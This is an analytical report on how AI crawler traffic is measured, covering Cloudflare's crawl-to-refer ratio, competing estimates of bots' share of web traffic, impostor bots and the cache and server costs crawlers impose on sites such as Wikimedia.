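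False names cause the opposite error, because an impostor's requests may be counted as those of the company it imitates. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) checked the names bots gave on glasp.co, a site of YouTube summaries, against Cloudflare's verification. Cloudflare verified 99.6% of the requests that named GPTBot but none that named Perplexity-User. Almost all the Perplexity-User requests came from networks the researchers did not associate with Perplexity. They could have come from impostors or from Perplexity's own bots running elsewhere.

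About half of the ChatGPT-User requests on glasp.co were also unverified, but these probably weren't impostors. Nearly all came from the network the researchers had listed for the bot, and there was almost exactly one for every verified request. Watanabe and Nakayashiki think the log probably recorded each fetch twice, but they could not determine why. It is unclear whether Radar's counts contain the same duplicates.

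### Is the published ratio an upper bound?

PPC Land argues that the real ratio can't be higher than the published one, because so many referrals go uncounted. This is true only if the count of fetches is complete. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

```
                                actual fetches      visible referrals
real ratio = published ratio × ----------------- × -------------------
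                                counted fetches     actual referrals
```

Uncounted referrals inflate the published crawl-to-refer ratio, and uncounted crawling lowers it.

An invented example shows how large the effects can be. Suppose a company's bots make 1,000,000 fetches from a site for training and 150,000 for search and answering users' questions. The company's services send the site 500 visitors, but only 100 arrive with a Referer header.

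| Fetches | Referrals | Pages per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| All declared bots: 1,150,000 | With a header: 100 | 11,500 |
| All declared bots: 1,150,000 | All: 500 | 2,300 |
| Search and user-triggered only: 150,000 | All: 500 | 300 |

Radar would publish a ratio of 11,500:1. For the real ratio to be that high, the company would need to have made 5,750,000 fetches in all, 4,600,000 of them by undeclared bots, or four for every declared fetch. In this example, the published ratio is very likely an upper bound on the real one.

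The published ratio is a much less reliable upper bound for a company whose visitors mostly arrive with the Referer header. If 70% of referrals were visible, the real ratio would be higher than the published one once undeclared fetches exceeded 43% of declared ones. Perplexity may be in this position, since its app usually passes the header and Cloudflare has accused it of undeclared crawling. For ChatGPT in late October 2026, when the header had almost disappeared, the published ratio was almost certainly too high.

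The table's second row compares everything the company's declared bots fetch with all the visitors the company sends back. The third row is more useful to a site owner deciding whether to allow the company's search crawler and user-triggered fetcher, because blocking the training crawler separately would leave those visits in place.

### Other versions of the ratio

Cloudflare also calculates the ratio for individual websites. Cloudflare's *Business Insights* describes a dashboard for its Enterprise Bot Management customers that covers the last 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. The dashboard identifies referred visitors by UTM tags instead of the Referer header, so it can count visits that Radar misses.

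In one October week, only 3 of SEOmator's 601 tagged ChatGPT visits had the header. A ratio based on tags would have been about 200 times lower that week than one based on headers, unless many other visits had the header but no tag.

Link tags can also miscount visitors. Seer Interactive's *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* reports that ChatGPT usually tags its citation links but not the links in its search results. Schwartz's *Gemini Stops Adding UTM Parameters To Cited URLs* (2026) reports that Google began tagging Gemini's links in early September 2026 and stopped around 28 September. A site owner could therefore have seen Gemini's ratio improve and then worsen without any change in the number of visitors. A tag also stays in the address when someone copies and shares a link, so a person who clicks it in an email can look like a visitor from ChatGPT.

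Microsoft offers a third version in Clarity, its web analytics service. It divides crawler requests by human sessions, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft Clarity card ranks which AI operators scrape most and refer least* (2026). Microsoft's *Understand Which AI Crawlers Drive Real Visits with AI Scrape-to-Referral Insights* presents it as a way to compare the content that bots take with the traffic they return. To count crawler requests, the site owner has to connect Clarity to a server or CDN, and Microsoft's *Bot activity* warns that the provider may charge for this.

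| Version | How it counts visits | Websites covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Radar | HTML requests with a Referer header that names the platform | All sites behind Cloudflare |
| Cloudflare Business Insights | Visitors identified by UTM tags | One customer's site |
| Microsoft Clarity | Human sessions from the AI company | One customer's site |

Ratios from different versions of the metric aren't comparable. A site owner who finds 500:1 in Business Insights and 5,000:1 for the same company on Radar can't conclude that the company sends their site more visitors per page fetched than it sends the average site.

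### One site's fetches and visits, page by page

Radar's totals cannot show how many visitors come from user-triggered fetches alone. Watanabe and Nakayashiki measured this between 27 October and 23 November 2026 on glasp.co, a site run by the company they founded. For each page, they combined Cloudflare's records of fetches by AI assistants, visits referred by those assistants and crawls by search engines.

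The site has one page for each YouTube video. Some pages have an article written from the video's transcript, and others are empty. The study covers tens of thousands of pages that ChatGPT-User fetched at least once. That bot made nearly all the verified assistant fetches.

In the study, ChatGPT-User made 1.24 fetches for every visit that ChatGPT referred, while OpenAI's October ratio on Radar was 782:1. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the study's figure leaves out GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, counts a visit as referred if it has either a header or a tag, and comes from a single site. Still, it shows that one part of a company's crawling can come close to one page per visitor while the combined ratio is in the hundreds.

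The ratio of 1.24 fetches per visit is uncertain. Only about a third of the visits referred by assistants went to pages that an assistant had fetched during the four weeks, and counting only those visits would give nearly four fetches per visit. On the other hand, the site's bot test stopped a large part of the requests referred by assistants before they reached the page. The ratio also fell from about 3.2 on the first three days to 1.1 afterwards, but the researchers collected the data for those three days late and may have lost some visits.

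Among the pages that assistants fetched, those with an article received 2.43 times as many referred visits per day as empty ones (95% confidence interval 2.22 to 2.66). This estimate adjusts for the age of the video and for how often assistants had fetched the page in the previous two weeks. Other ways of counting put the figure between about 1.7 and 2.7. Unadjusted visits per fetch were 1.87 times as high on pages with articles, so a site's crawl-to-refer ratio may depend partly on what its pages offer a reader.

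The comparison doesn't show that adding an article brings more visitors. Glasp chose which pages would get articles largely based on demand, including demand from AI assistants. It also withdrew many articles that had attracted little search or assistant activity, which put those pages in the empty group. The adjustment can't remove all of this difference, because most pages had no fetches in the earlier two weeks.

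The researchers also expected ChatGPT-User to return more often to empty pages, but their main estimate was that it returned 16% less often. The difference shrank to 4% when they counted every fetch instead of only repeat fetches.

Of the pages ChatGPT-User fetched, 57.8% had received no verified crawl from Googlebot or Bingbot in roughly the previous four weeks. These pages may still have been in Google's or Bing's index, since search engines can keep a page for a long time without revisiting it. Among pages with a full four weeks of earlier records, the share fell from 90.2% when the researchers looked back 7 days to 61.4% when they looked back 28. Still, the result suggests that assistants often fetch pages that search engines seldom revisit.

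The study covers one type of content over four weeks, and its authors benefit from traffic to the site. They fixed their plan in advance but kept it private, and they have not released the logs. Claude models wrote the data collector, ran the analysis and drafted the paper. Claude models also wrote separate code that reproduced the main estimates.

### Replies and interests

Anthropic replied in September 2025 that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its referrals were growing fast. Its referrals did grow fast, though its crawl-to-refer ratio fell steeply only after May 2026. OpenAI did not respond to reporters at the time, according to Çelebi. Perplexity did not dispute the numbers, and replied that publishers can choose not to make their content public and that copyright law distinguishes facts from the way someone expresses them.

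PPC Land's more basic objection is that the ratio measures training crawlers on sending visitors to sites, which they were never built to do. This is a good reason not to read a high ratio as evidence that a company's search product rarely links to its sources.

Publishers answer, as Lee and Payne put it, that they lose the visits that would have funded their work and also pay to serve the bots. Serving a bot costs money whatever its purpose.

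Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which provides analytics to thousands of publishers' sites. Page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still brought less than 1% of publishers' page views. AI services had therefore not replaced the lost visits, though these figures don't show that crawling caused the loss.

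The ratio is a poor measure of serving cost, however. In October 2026 Googlebot made twice as many requests on Cloudflare's network as ClaudeBot, although Google's ratio was far lower than Anthropic's. A site owner estimating server load needs the number of requests and the work each one causes, and neither depends on how many visitors the crawler's operator sends.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in how people read the ratio. It introduced the metric the same day it announced new ways for site owners to seek payment from AI companies, and Belson and Rhea's post promotes its blocking tools. Lee and Payne call the imbalance "fundamentally unfair" and encourage customers to use the dashboard's figures in negotiations with AI companies. But Cloudflare published its formula and the main caveats in the first post, which Forrester says is more than most companies do.

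## Estimates of the share of web traffic that comes from bots

In June 2026, bots made about 57.5% of requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network and about 35% of requests for files of all kinds. Other companies estimate that bots account for 44% to 53% of traffic. Estimates for AI bots alone range from 4% to 13%. Much of the disagreement arises because the companies count different things on different sites.

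### The main estimates

Matthew Prince posted the 57.5% figure on 3 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). It comes from Radar, which also publishes a series for all types of content. In that series, bots made 35.5% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare's annual review, ranging from 2.4% in early April to 6.4% in late June. Googlebot, which the review counts separately, made another 4.5%.

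*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, put bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 *Bad Bot Report*. The 2025 edition used data from 2024, so the 53% probably describes 2025. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) cites an estimate of 49% from Fastly, a content delivery network. It also reports that 51Degrees, a technology company, analysed more than 3 billion website visits in the year to May 2026 and found that AI bots made 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year earlier.

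In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) reports that 44% of the 9.8 million visitors his bot-detection service recorded in 30 days were bots.

| Estimate | Share | Bots included | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% | All | HTML requests | Early June 2026 |
| Imperva | 53% | All | Traffic to applications it protects | 2026 report |
| Fastly | 49% | All | Web traffic | Before September 2026 |
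| Packer | 44% | All except AI agents browsing for a person | Visitors | November 2026 |
| Cloudflare | 35.5% | All | All requests | July–September 2026 |
| 51Degrees | 13% | AI bots, with Bing's but not Googlebot | Sessions | Year to May 2026 |
| Cloudflare | 4.2% | AI bots without Googlebot | HTML requests | 2025 |

Akamai, another CDN, reported growth instead of a share. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI helped drive a 300% rise in Akamai's measure of bot traffic last year. On Cloudflare's network, bots' share of all requests was 30.4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 30.5% in the first quarter of 2026. If bot traffic there had quadrupled, as a 300% rise implies, while human traffic stayed level, the share would have gone from 30% to about 63%. Akamai's figure may cover a narrower category, such as AI bots, or its customers may have had a very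 different year.

Nearly all of these companies sell tools that detect or block bots.

### One log, three shares

The measured share of traffic that comes from bots can depend heavily on the unit counted. In an invented one-hour log from a small site, 20 people each open two pages, and their browsers load nine other files per page. Three bots also visit, including a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome in its user agent.

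| Client | HTML pages | Other files | All requests | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 360 | 400 | 20 |
| Googlebot | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| GPTBot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Scraper posing as Chrome | 30 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 | 25 |

Three analysts could describe this hour as follows:

- Bots made 60% of requests for HTML pages (60 of 100).
- Bots made 20% of all requests (100 of 500).
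- AI bots made 4% of visits (1 of 25).

All three shares are correct. Counting Googlebot as an AI bot would triple the last one to 12%, and counting the scraper as a person would halve the first to 30%. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, uses a different unit in its *State of the Bots*, the number of AI bot visits per human visit. In this example, that would be one AI bot visit for every 20 human visits.

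Many bots fetch only the HTML, which explains both the gap between Cloudflare's two figures and the gap between 60% and 20% in the example. An HTML count can also miss some bot activity. Akamai found AI crawlers shifting towards POST requests, which send data to a server, as a web form does. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports that online shops received 44.8% of these requests, but Akamai didn't say what the bots were doing there.

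Counting sessions instead of requests can change which company looks busiest. In 51Degrees' data, Amazon's bot made 4.1% of sessions and OpenAI's bots made 0.09%. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) reports that GPTBot made 17.0% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in early 2026, and Amazonbot made 5.3%. A crawler that fetches thousands of pages in one long session would have a small share of sessions but a large share of requests. 51Degrees and Cloudflare also see different sites. Benjamin suggests that OpenAI may have already scraped most of the open web by May 2025, but GPTBot was still the second-busiest crawler on Cloudflare's network almost a year later.

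The mix of sites also affects the security companies' figures. TechnologyChecker argues that Imperva's figure is high because Imperva protects login pages, checkouts and APIs, where automated abuse concentrates. DataDome, which also sells bot protection, found that half of its AI bot traffic came from Meta (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). On Cloudflare's network, Meta's main AI crawler makes about a ninth of AI bot requests.

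The bot share varies even more by location. In one week of June 2026, bots made 76.6% of the requests that reached Cloudflare from Singapore, 49.4% of those from the United States and 11.8% of those from Mexico. Bots run in data centres, and Singapore has many data centres.

### When bots overtook people

Bots already made more HTML requests than people in 2025, according to Cloudflare's annual review, although Prince presented the June 2026 figure as a crossover that had come more than a year early. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests and people about 43%, so bots of all kinds made about 57%, nearly the same as in June 2026. People made 43.5% over the whole of 2025, according to PPC Land. Their share had recovered to 47% by 2 December, which was still less than the bots' share.

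Weiss of Cloudflare reported in March 2026 that bots had overtaken people in page requests for the first time, three months before Prince reported the same. Their series may classify requests differently, and Prince called the classification "a bit messy". Either way, Cloudflare's data don't show people losing a long-held majority of page requests in spring 2026.

The series for all content shows steadier growth, though some of that may also come from changes in how traffic is classified. TechnologyChecker found that the bot share averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% for the rest of the month. The share jumped on 24 September, including in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Traffic itself is unlikely to have changed in all three countries overnight, so Cloudflare probably changed what it counts as automated.

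Measured traffic from AI agents, meaning assistants that browse and act for a person, is far too small to explain the crossover, although Tech Times attributes it to them. In the first quarter of 2026, agents made 0.16% of requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, and Packer found that they were 0.2% of visitors in November. Both counts could miss agents that look like ordinary browsers, but Cloudflare would probably have counted those agents as people, lowering the bot share.

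Specialists quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* were also unimpressed. Rynne Whitnah called the change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one." She said that scrapers and search indexing had put bots ahead of people long ago, and that Google's cached copies of pages keep some human reading out of the count.

### Bots under false names

Cloudflare Radar counts AI bot traffic by matching user agents against a public list of names, according to the service's *Glossary*, so the count includes traffic that falsely uses one of those names.

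Website consultant Slobodan Manić describes AI crawler traffic to his own site, nohacks.co, in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years*. In August 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard showed about 3,000 AI crawler requests to the site in 24 hours. About half of them (1,510) carried the name CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive whose collection many AI developers have used for training. ChatGPT-User came second with 375 requests.

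Manić then exported the addresses that the crawlers had requested. The 100 most requested addresses drew 1,028 requests, almost none for anything he had written. The requests were for files such as `/.ssh/known_hosts`, `/.env.production` and `/.aws/config`, where a site owner might leave passwords or keys exposed. Two of the files, `/.mcp.json` and `/.continue/config.json`, hold settings for AI agents and coding assistants. Common Crawl has no reason to request these files, so the client was almost certainly a credential scanner using Common Crawl's name. Manić could not confirm this from the IP addresses, because his Cloudflare plan doesn't show them for each request.

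The scanner showed up only as AI crawler traffic. It did not appear in the site's security log, which records only requests that break a rule.

Other companies have seen the same kind of impersonation on a larger scale. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* reports scanners that forge the names of those companies' crawlers. Six million requests are negligible on a network the size of Cloudflare's, so impostors probably don't distort the global shares much, but on a small site they can make more requests than any real AI crawler.

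Bots can also pass for people. The blog lopes.id describes a site where Cloudflare's analytics showed 33,840 visits and the same number of page views in a day, even with the filter for excluding bots switched on. Real readers sometimes open a second page, so the author concluded that the visitors were bots. According to Cloudflare's *Glossary* of bot terms, the company's general bot detection scores each request from 1 to 99 and treats anything below 30 as likely automated. A bot that imitates a browser well enough to score 30 or higher is therefore counted as likely human.

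### Crawling by purpose

Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, and mixed-use crawlers for more than 36%. Training's share was nearly 80% in the year to August 2025, but it did not necessarily fall, because the two figures are shares of different totals. The 2026 total includes mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot, whereas the 2025 shares for training, search and users' requests add up to 100% without them.

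The last column of this table removes mixed-use crawlers from each set of figures.

| Period | Training | Search | User-triggered | Mixed-use | Training, without mixed-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to August 2025 | 80% | 18% | 2% | Left out | 80% |
| January–March 2026 | 44.6% | 8.1% | | 44.7% | 81% |
| June 2026 | 52% | | | Over 36% | About 81% |
| July–September 2026 | 47.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 38.9% | 78% |

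On this common base, training made up about four-fifths of crawling in every period. The comparison is approximate because Cloudflare has since relabelled some crawling. When TechnologyChecker downloaded the August 2026 data again in October, search's share had fallen from 16.5% to 8.4% and training's had risen by the same amount. The last row uses the new labels.

Weiss and colleagues compare training's 52% share in June with 22% in spring 2025. That spring was an unusual baseline because a surge in Googlebot's crawling raised the mixed-use share and so lowered the others. By the third quarter of 2025, training was already at 40.8% under the new labels. They also describe pure search crawling as a small and declining share, but under the new labels it grew from 1.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

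HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, says that training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic and that their share is falling. The figure isn't comparable with Cloudflare's because HUMAN's total includes scrapers and agents as well as crawlers.

Some press reports present these shares of AI crawling as shares of all web traffic. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) states that training crawlers made 50.6% of all traffic, search bots 10.7%, and all bots together 57.4%. This is impossible because the first two figures add up to 61.3%. They closely resemble Radar's shares of AI crawling. If AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025 and four-fifths of their crawling was for training, training crawlers made roughly 3% of HTML requests.

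TechnologyChecker makes a similar mistake when it says that AI accounts for a third of all automated requests. Weiss reports the same categories as shares of verified bot traffic, which excludes bots that Cloudflare hasn't verified. In 2025, AI bots other than Googlebot made about 7% of automated HTML requests.

### Growth of user-triggered fetching

User-triggered fetching grew faster than any other kind of AI crawling in 2025. Cloudflare reports that its volume rose more than 21-fold between January and early December, though the company's headline figure for the year is lower, at "over 15x". Nearly all of the growth came from ChatGPT-User. That bot's traffic began to follow a weekly pattern and dipped from June to August, which suggests that students and office workers triggered many of the fetches.

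User-triggered fetching started from a small base. At its peak in 2025, training crawling was 32 times as large. Excluding mixed-use crawlers, user-triggered fetching rose from about 2% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025 to about 6% in the third quarter of 2026. That is still fast growth, but it does not appear to be another 21-fold increase in a year.

These shares may be too low. Claude-User made 10.8% of verified-bot requests in June 2026, more than GPTBot, yet user-triggered fetches made up only 2.6% of AI crawling in Radar's data on crawl purpose for roughly the same weeks. Radar may have left Claude-User out of that data or put it in another category. Claude-User's share had been below 3.1% in May, and so sudden a rise may not reflect growth. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare had probably just begun to verify the bot.

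Growth rates for agents are higher still. HUMAN Security reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. DataDome reported a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. But Packer, who sells agent detection and so had little reason to understate the number, found only about one agent for every 300 visitors in November, after excluding ordinary bots.

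### The forecast of 1,000 times human traffic

On Cloudflare's earnings call in August 2026, chief financial officer Thomas Seifert said that non-human traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years if current trends continue. Prince repeated the forecast in a podcast published on 26 September. Both said that human traffic would not shrink and that they had been wrong before. In November 2025, Prince had predicted that bot traffic would exceed human traffic in the second half of 2027. He later moved the date to the first half of that year, then announced in June 2026 that it had already happened.

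Manić considers this record the strongest argument for taking the forecast seriously, because Cloudflare's errors had all been underestimates. The argument is weaker if bot traffic had already overtaken human traffic in 2025, as the annual review indicates.

The growth in Cloudflare's published data is also far too slow to reach 1,000 bot requests per human request in five years. In June 2026, bots made about 1.35 requests for HTML pages for every one made by humans, and that ratio would have to grow 3.7-fold every year to reach 1,000. For requests of all kinds, the ratio rose 28%, from 0.43 to 0.55, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, it would be about 1.9 in 2031.

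The forecast therefore depends on a small, fast-growing part of the traffic becoming nearly all of it, and agents are the obvious candidate. If DataDome's figure is a quarterly growth rate and that rate lasted, agent traffic would quadruple every year. After five years, one agent per 300 human visitors would become about 3.5 agents per human, if the number of people stayed the same. Each agent would then have to make hundreds of times as many requests as a person to bring the total to 1,000 for every human request. Tech Times says an agent shopping for a camera can open thousands of pages where a person opens five, but gives no measurements. Sandi Besen of IBM says a research agent runs around 20 searches per question.

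*Building an open Agentic Internet*, a Cloudflare post by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, reports that repeat fetches of unchanged pages already account for billions of requests. Manić objects that a forecast of traffic volume counts this waste, and requests from the scanner on his own site, as demand.

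## Server logs and the cost of serving AI crawlers

Bots can make up a much larger share of a site's costs than of its traffic. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, reported that bots accounted for about 35% of the sites' page views early that year but at least 65% of their most expensive traffic. These figures cover bots of every kind, so AI companies' share is uncertain.

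### Why a crawler's request can cost more

Readers tend to want the same pages, so one stored copy can serve many people. For example, one stored copy of Wikipedia's article on its own reliability was about 17 hours old and had served 42 requests, according to *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025), a talk by a Wikimedia engineer.

A crawler collecting a whole site requests every page, including those that hardly anyone reads. Few of these are in the cache, so the origin server has to generate most of them. Each new copy then goes into the cache, where it will probably expire or be replaced by another page before anyone requests it again.

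Caching everything would not solve the problem. Mouzeli points out that Wikimedia holds petabytes of media, that many pages exist in several versions, and that some responses are specific to one user. A cache also identifies a page by its full address, so `/bread?sort=new` and `/bread?sort=price` take up two entries even if they show the same products. A crawler can get stuck on a site that generates many such addresses. PPC Land's *AI bots hammered WordPress cart pages 3.75M times in a day* reports that ClaudeBot made 3.75 million requests to add-to-cart links on sites hosted by Kinsta, compared with 0.71 million by Googlebot.

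A crawler can also increase the load from readers' requests by pushing popular pages out of the cache. Many caches, including Cloudflare's, discard the least recently used (LRU) page when they are full. Suppose a cache has room for three pages and holds A, B and C, which readers open all day. A crawler fetches X, Y and Z, which replace them. The next requests for A, B and C then have to go to the origin server. The crawler's three requests have caused six trips to the origin, and three of those appear in the log as readers' requests.

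Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026), in *Beyond Bot Labels*, used the log of a Polish online shop to measure how often visitors' requests push pages out of a cache before shoppers request them. They replayed 12.7 million requests through a simulated cache and attributed each shopper's miss of this kind to the session that had pushed the page out. The top 1% of sessions caused 48.8% of these misses. Within that top group, sessions that didn't carry a crawler's name caused 49.1% of the misses, so an owner who looked only at user agents would have overlooked about half of them.

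The shop's log runs from November 2019 to May 2020, before today's AI crawlers existed. It shows how a few sessions can make a cache less effective, but not how often AI crawlers do this. The method also ignores any benefit from a session. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a crawler that revisits popular pages can help readers by keeping those pages in the cache. To test their ranking, they removed 539 sessions one at a time from a version of the log with simulated bots added. Removing the sessions they had ranked as most harmful generally made the most difference (rank correlation 0.80).

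According to Wildani and Ahmad in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, a Cloudflare post from April 2026, the way AI crawlers fetch pages makes cache misses more likely. The crawlers read deep into a site, often in long sequential scans, and many of their requests lead to missing pages or redirects. A company may run many copies of its crawler at once, and because these don't share what they have fetched, several can request the same file. Wildani and Ahmad also modelled an AI assistant that searches repeatedly to improve an answer. Typically, 70% to 100% of its requests in each round were for pages it had not yet fetched.

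### Wikimedia

Wikimedia runs its own CDN, with two main data centres and five smaller caching centres around the world. It serves about 25 billion page views a month, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation to the IETF by Petrillo and Müller. A nearby centre usually answers a reader's request. If it has no copy, it forwards the request to a main data centre.

The 65% figure comes from Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. They call traffic "expensive" if the requests reach the main data centres. The term describes how far a request travels through the system, and they did not add up processor time or money.

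They found the bots while moving some of their systems. Web browsers normally run the JavaScript in a page, but only a fraction of the clients behind the expensive traffic did. After investigating further, they concluded that at least 65% of this traffic came from bots, but they don't explain their method. The share could be higher, because a bot that operates a real browser also runs JavaScript and could pass for a person.

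The two percentages allow a rough comparison. If bots make 35 of every 100 page views and 65 of every 100 expensive requests, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to reach a main data centre:

```
 65 / 35
--------- = 3.4
 35 / 65
```

The true multiple may differ, because some of the expensive requests may not count as page views.

Images and video added a separate cost. People and bots used 50% more bandwidth to download multimedia from Wikimedia in the spring of 2025 than in January 2024. Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the increase to programs that scrape Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed files, to supply images to AI models. Some later accounts overstate the increase, such as Petrillo and Müller's slides, which describe a 50% rise in all bandwidth. The original post limits the figure to multimedia.

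The growth left less spare capacity for sudden peaks. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled without difficulty. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and some readers waited longer for pages. Engineers fixed the problem by rerouting traffic.

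People watching a video caused that peak, and bots probably made a modest contribution by raising the level it started from. If all of Wikimedia's traffic was multimedia, and bots had already raised it from 100 units to 150 by December, the video would have taken it to 300. Without the bots, it would have reached 250, or one-sixth less. Both assumptions increase the bots' estimated share, so one-sixth of the peak is close to the most they could have added. Mueller and colleagues don't say whether the smaller peak would still have filled the connections.

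Mueller and colleagues report that, besides the encyclopedia, crawlers scraped the tools Wikimedia's programmers use, including its code review site and bug tracker. These tools have few human users but a great many pages, one for every proposed change or reported bug, so a cache offers them little protection. Wikimedia's reliability engineers had to keep blocking crawlers to stop them slowing the sites for readers, which Mueller and colleagues call a "constant disruption".

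Wikimedia may have caused some of the load itself. Commenting on a reprint of the post in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, an editor called HaeB noted that anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of Commons files for more than a decade. A company that wanted the images had little choice but to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape text that is available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site.

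That same week, Wikimedia updated its rules for bots and asked them to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, or 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a crawler would need about ten years to copy one petabyte. The limit protects the network, but a company that wants the full collection has a strong incentive to ignore it.

Wikimedia staff have since added detail, mostly in talks. In one talk, Petrillo and Müller describe the traffic peak of 8 May 2025, when the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. Editors kept updating the article, and each edit made the stored copies out of date just as readers were rushing to the page. Human traffic can therefore put a heavy load on servers too, at least for short periods. The talk also reports that some crawlers ignore robots.txt or get around rate limits, and that several teams at one large company may collect the same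 data without knowing about the others.

In October 2025, Mouzeli said that crawlers were increasingly using residential proxies, which route requests through home internet connections so that they appear to come from ordinary readers. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Wikimedia had agreed to sell high-volume access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. The paper still relies on the spring 2025 figures for the load from crawlers.

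### What the logs can attribute to AI

Wikimedia's 65% is the share of its resource-intensive requests that come from all bots, including search engines and presumably archives and researchers' scripts. Mueller and colleagues wrote only "bots", and Mueller confirmed under the reprint that the figure is the sum of all bot traffic across all projects. It is often quoted as a figure for AI. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes 35% of Wikimedia's page views and more than 65% of its resource-intensive requests to AI bots.

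The evidence that AI companies caused much of the increase is circumstantial but fairly strong. The growth began in early 2024, when developers wanted images as well as text for their models, and it was concentrated in a huge collection of labelled, freely licensed pictures. Search engines had crawled Wikimedia for many years without a comparable rise. This evidence doesn't show what percentage of the increase came from AI companies, and Mueller and colleagues don't break the traffic down by company.

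A better log would only partly help, because it can record how many bytes a client took, whether the page was in the cache and whether the client ran JavaScript, but not why the client fetched the page. User agents don't reliably show the purpose either. When Chen and colleagues asked the assistant made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about pages on their own test sites, the requests arrived under ordinary browser names from more than a thousand networks. Wikimedia would have had little reason to classify such requests as AI traffic.

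Small organisations often have even less evidence of which requests come from AI crawlers. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State. AI bots and other crawlers make up an estimated 80–95% of its traffic, enough to slow the site for people. The evidence is that requests for data of regional interest came from all over the world, and at intervals too regular for a person. Both patterns are good signs of automation, but they don't show whether a scraper is collecting data to train a language model or for some other purpose.

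### Simulated AI traffic in a Varnish cache

An experiment avoids the problem of attribution because the researchers know which requests they made. For *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues built a small CDN modelled on Wikimedia's and measured how AI traffic affected its cache. The cache ran on Varnish, which Wikimedia also uses to keep its most requested pages in memory. The researchers concluded that even modest amounts of AI traffic make a cache much less efficient. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, the miss rate doubled when AI traffic made up 25% of requests and tripled when it made up all of them.

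Most of the damage therefore came early. As an invented example, suppose the miss rate was 10% with human traffic alone. The last column of the table shows the result if each kind of traffic kept the miss rate it had on its own.

| AI share of requests | Miss rate in the test | Miss rate without interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

At 25%, simple mixing would raise the miss rate by half, but in the test the miss rate doubled, probably because human and AI requests pushed each other's pages out of the cache, as in the example with six pages. Some of the gap could also come from the AI traffic itself, if it repeated fewer requests when there was less of it.

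If AI traffic comes on top of human traffic, the load on the origin server grows by more than the miss rate does. At a miss rate of 10%, 10 of every 100 human requests reach the origin. Adding 33 AI requests brings the AI share to 25% and the miss rate to 20%, so about 27 of the 133 requests reach the origin. The origin then handles nearly three times as many requests as before, although total traffic has grown by only a third.

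Cloudflare has seen a smaller effect in practice. Wildani and Ahmad compared the hit rate on one of its cache servers with and without the AI crawlers Cloudflare could identify. The rate was clearly lower with the crawlers included, but they call the impact "still relatively limited" and give no number. This is consistent with the experiment, since AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, compared with 25% in the test. A site with many crawlers and few readers would be closer to the test conditions. Wildani, who also worked on the experiment, has a professional interest in the problem because Cloudflare is designing caches that treat AI traffic separately.

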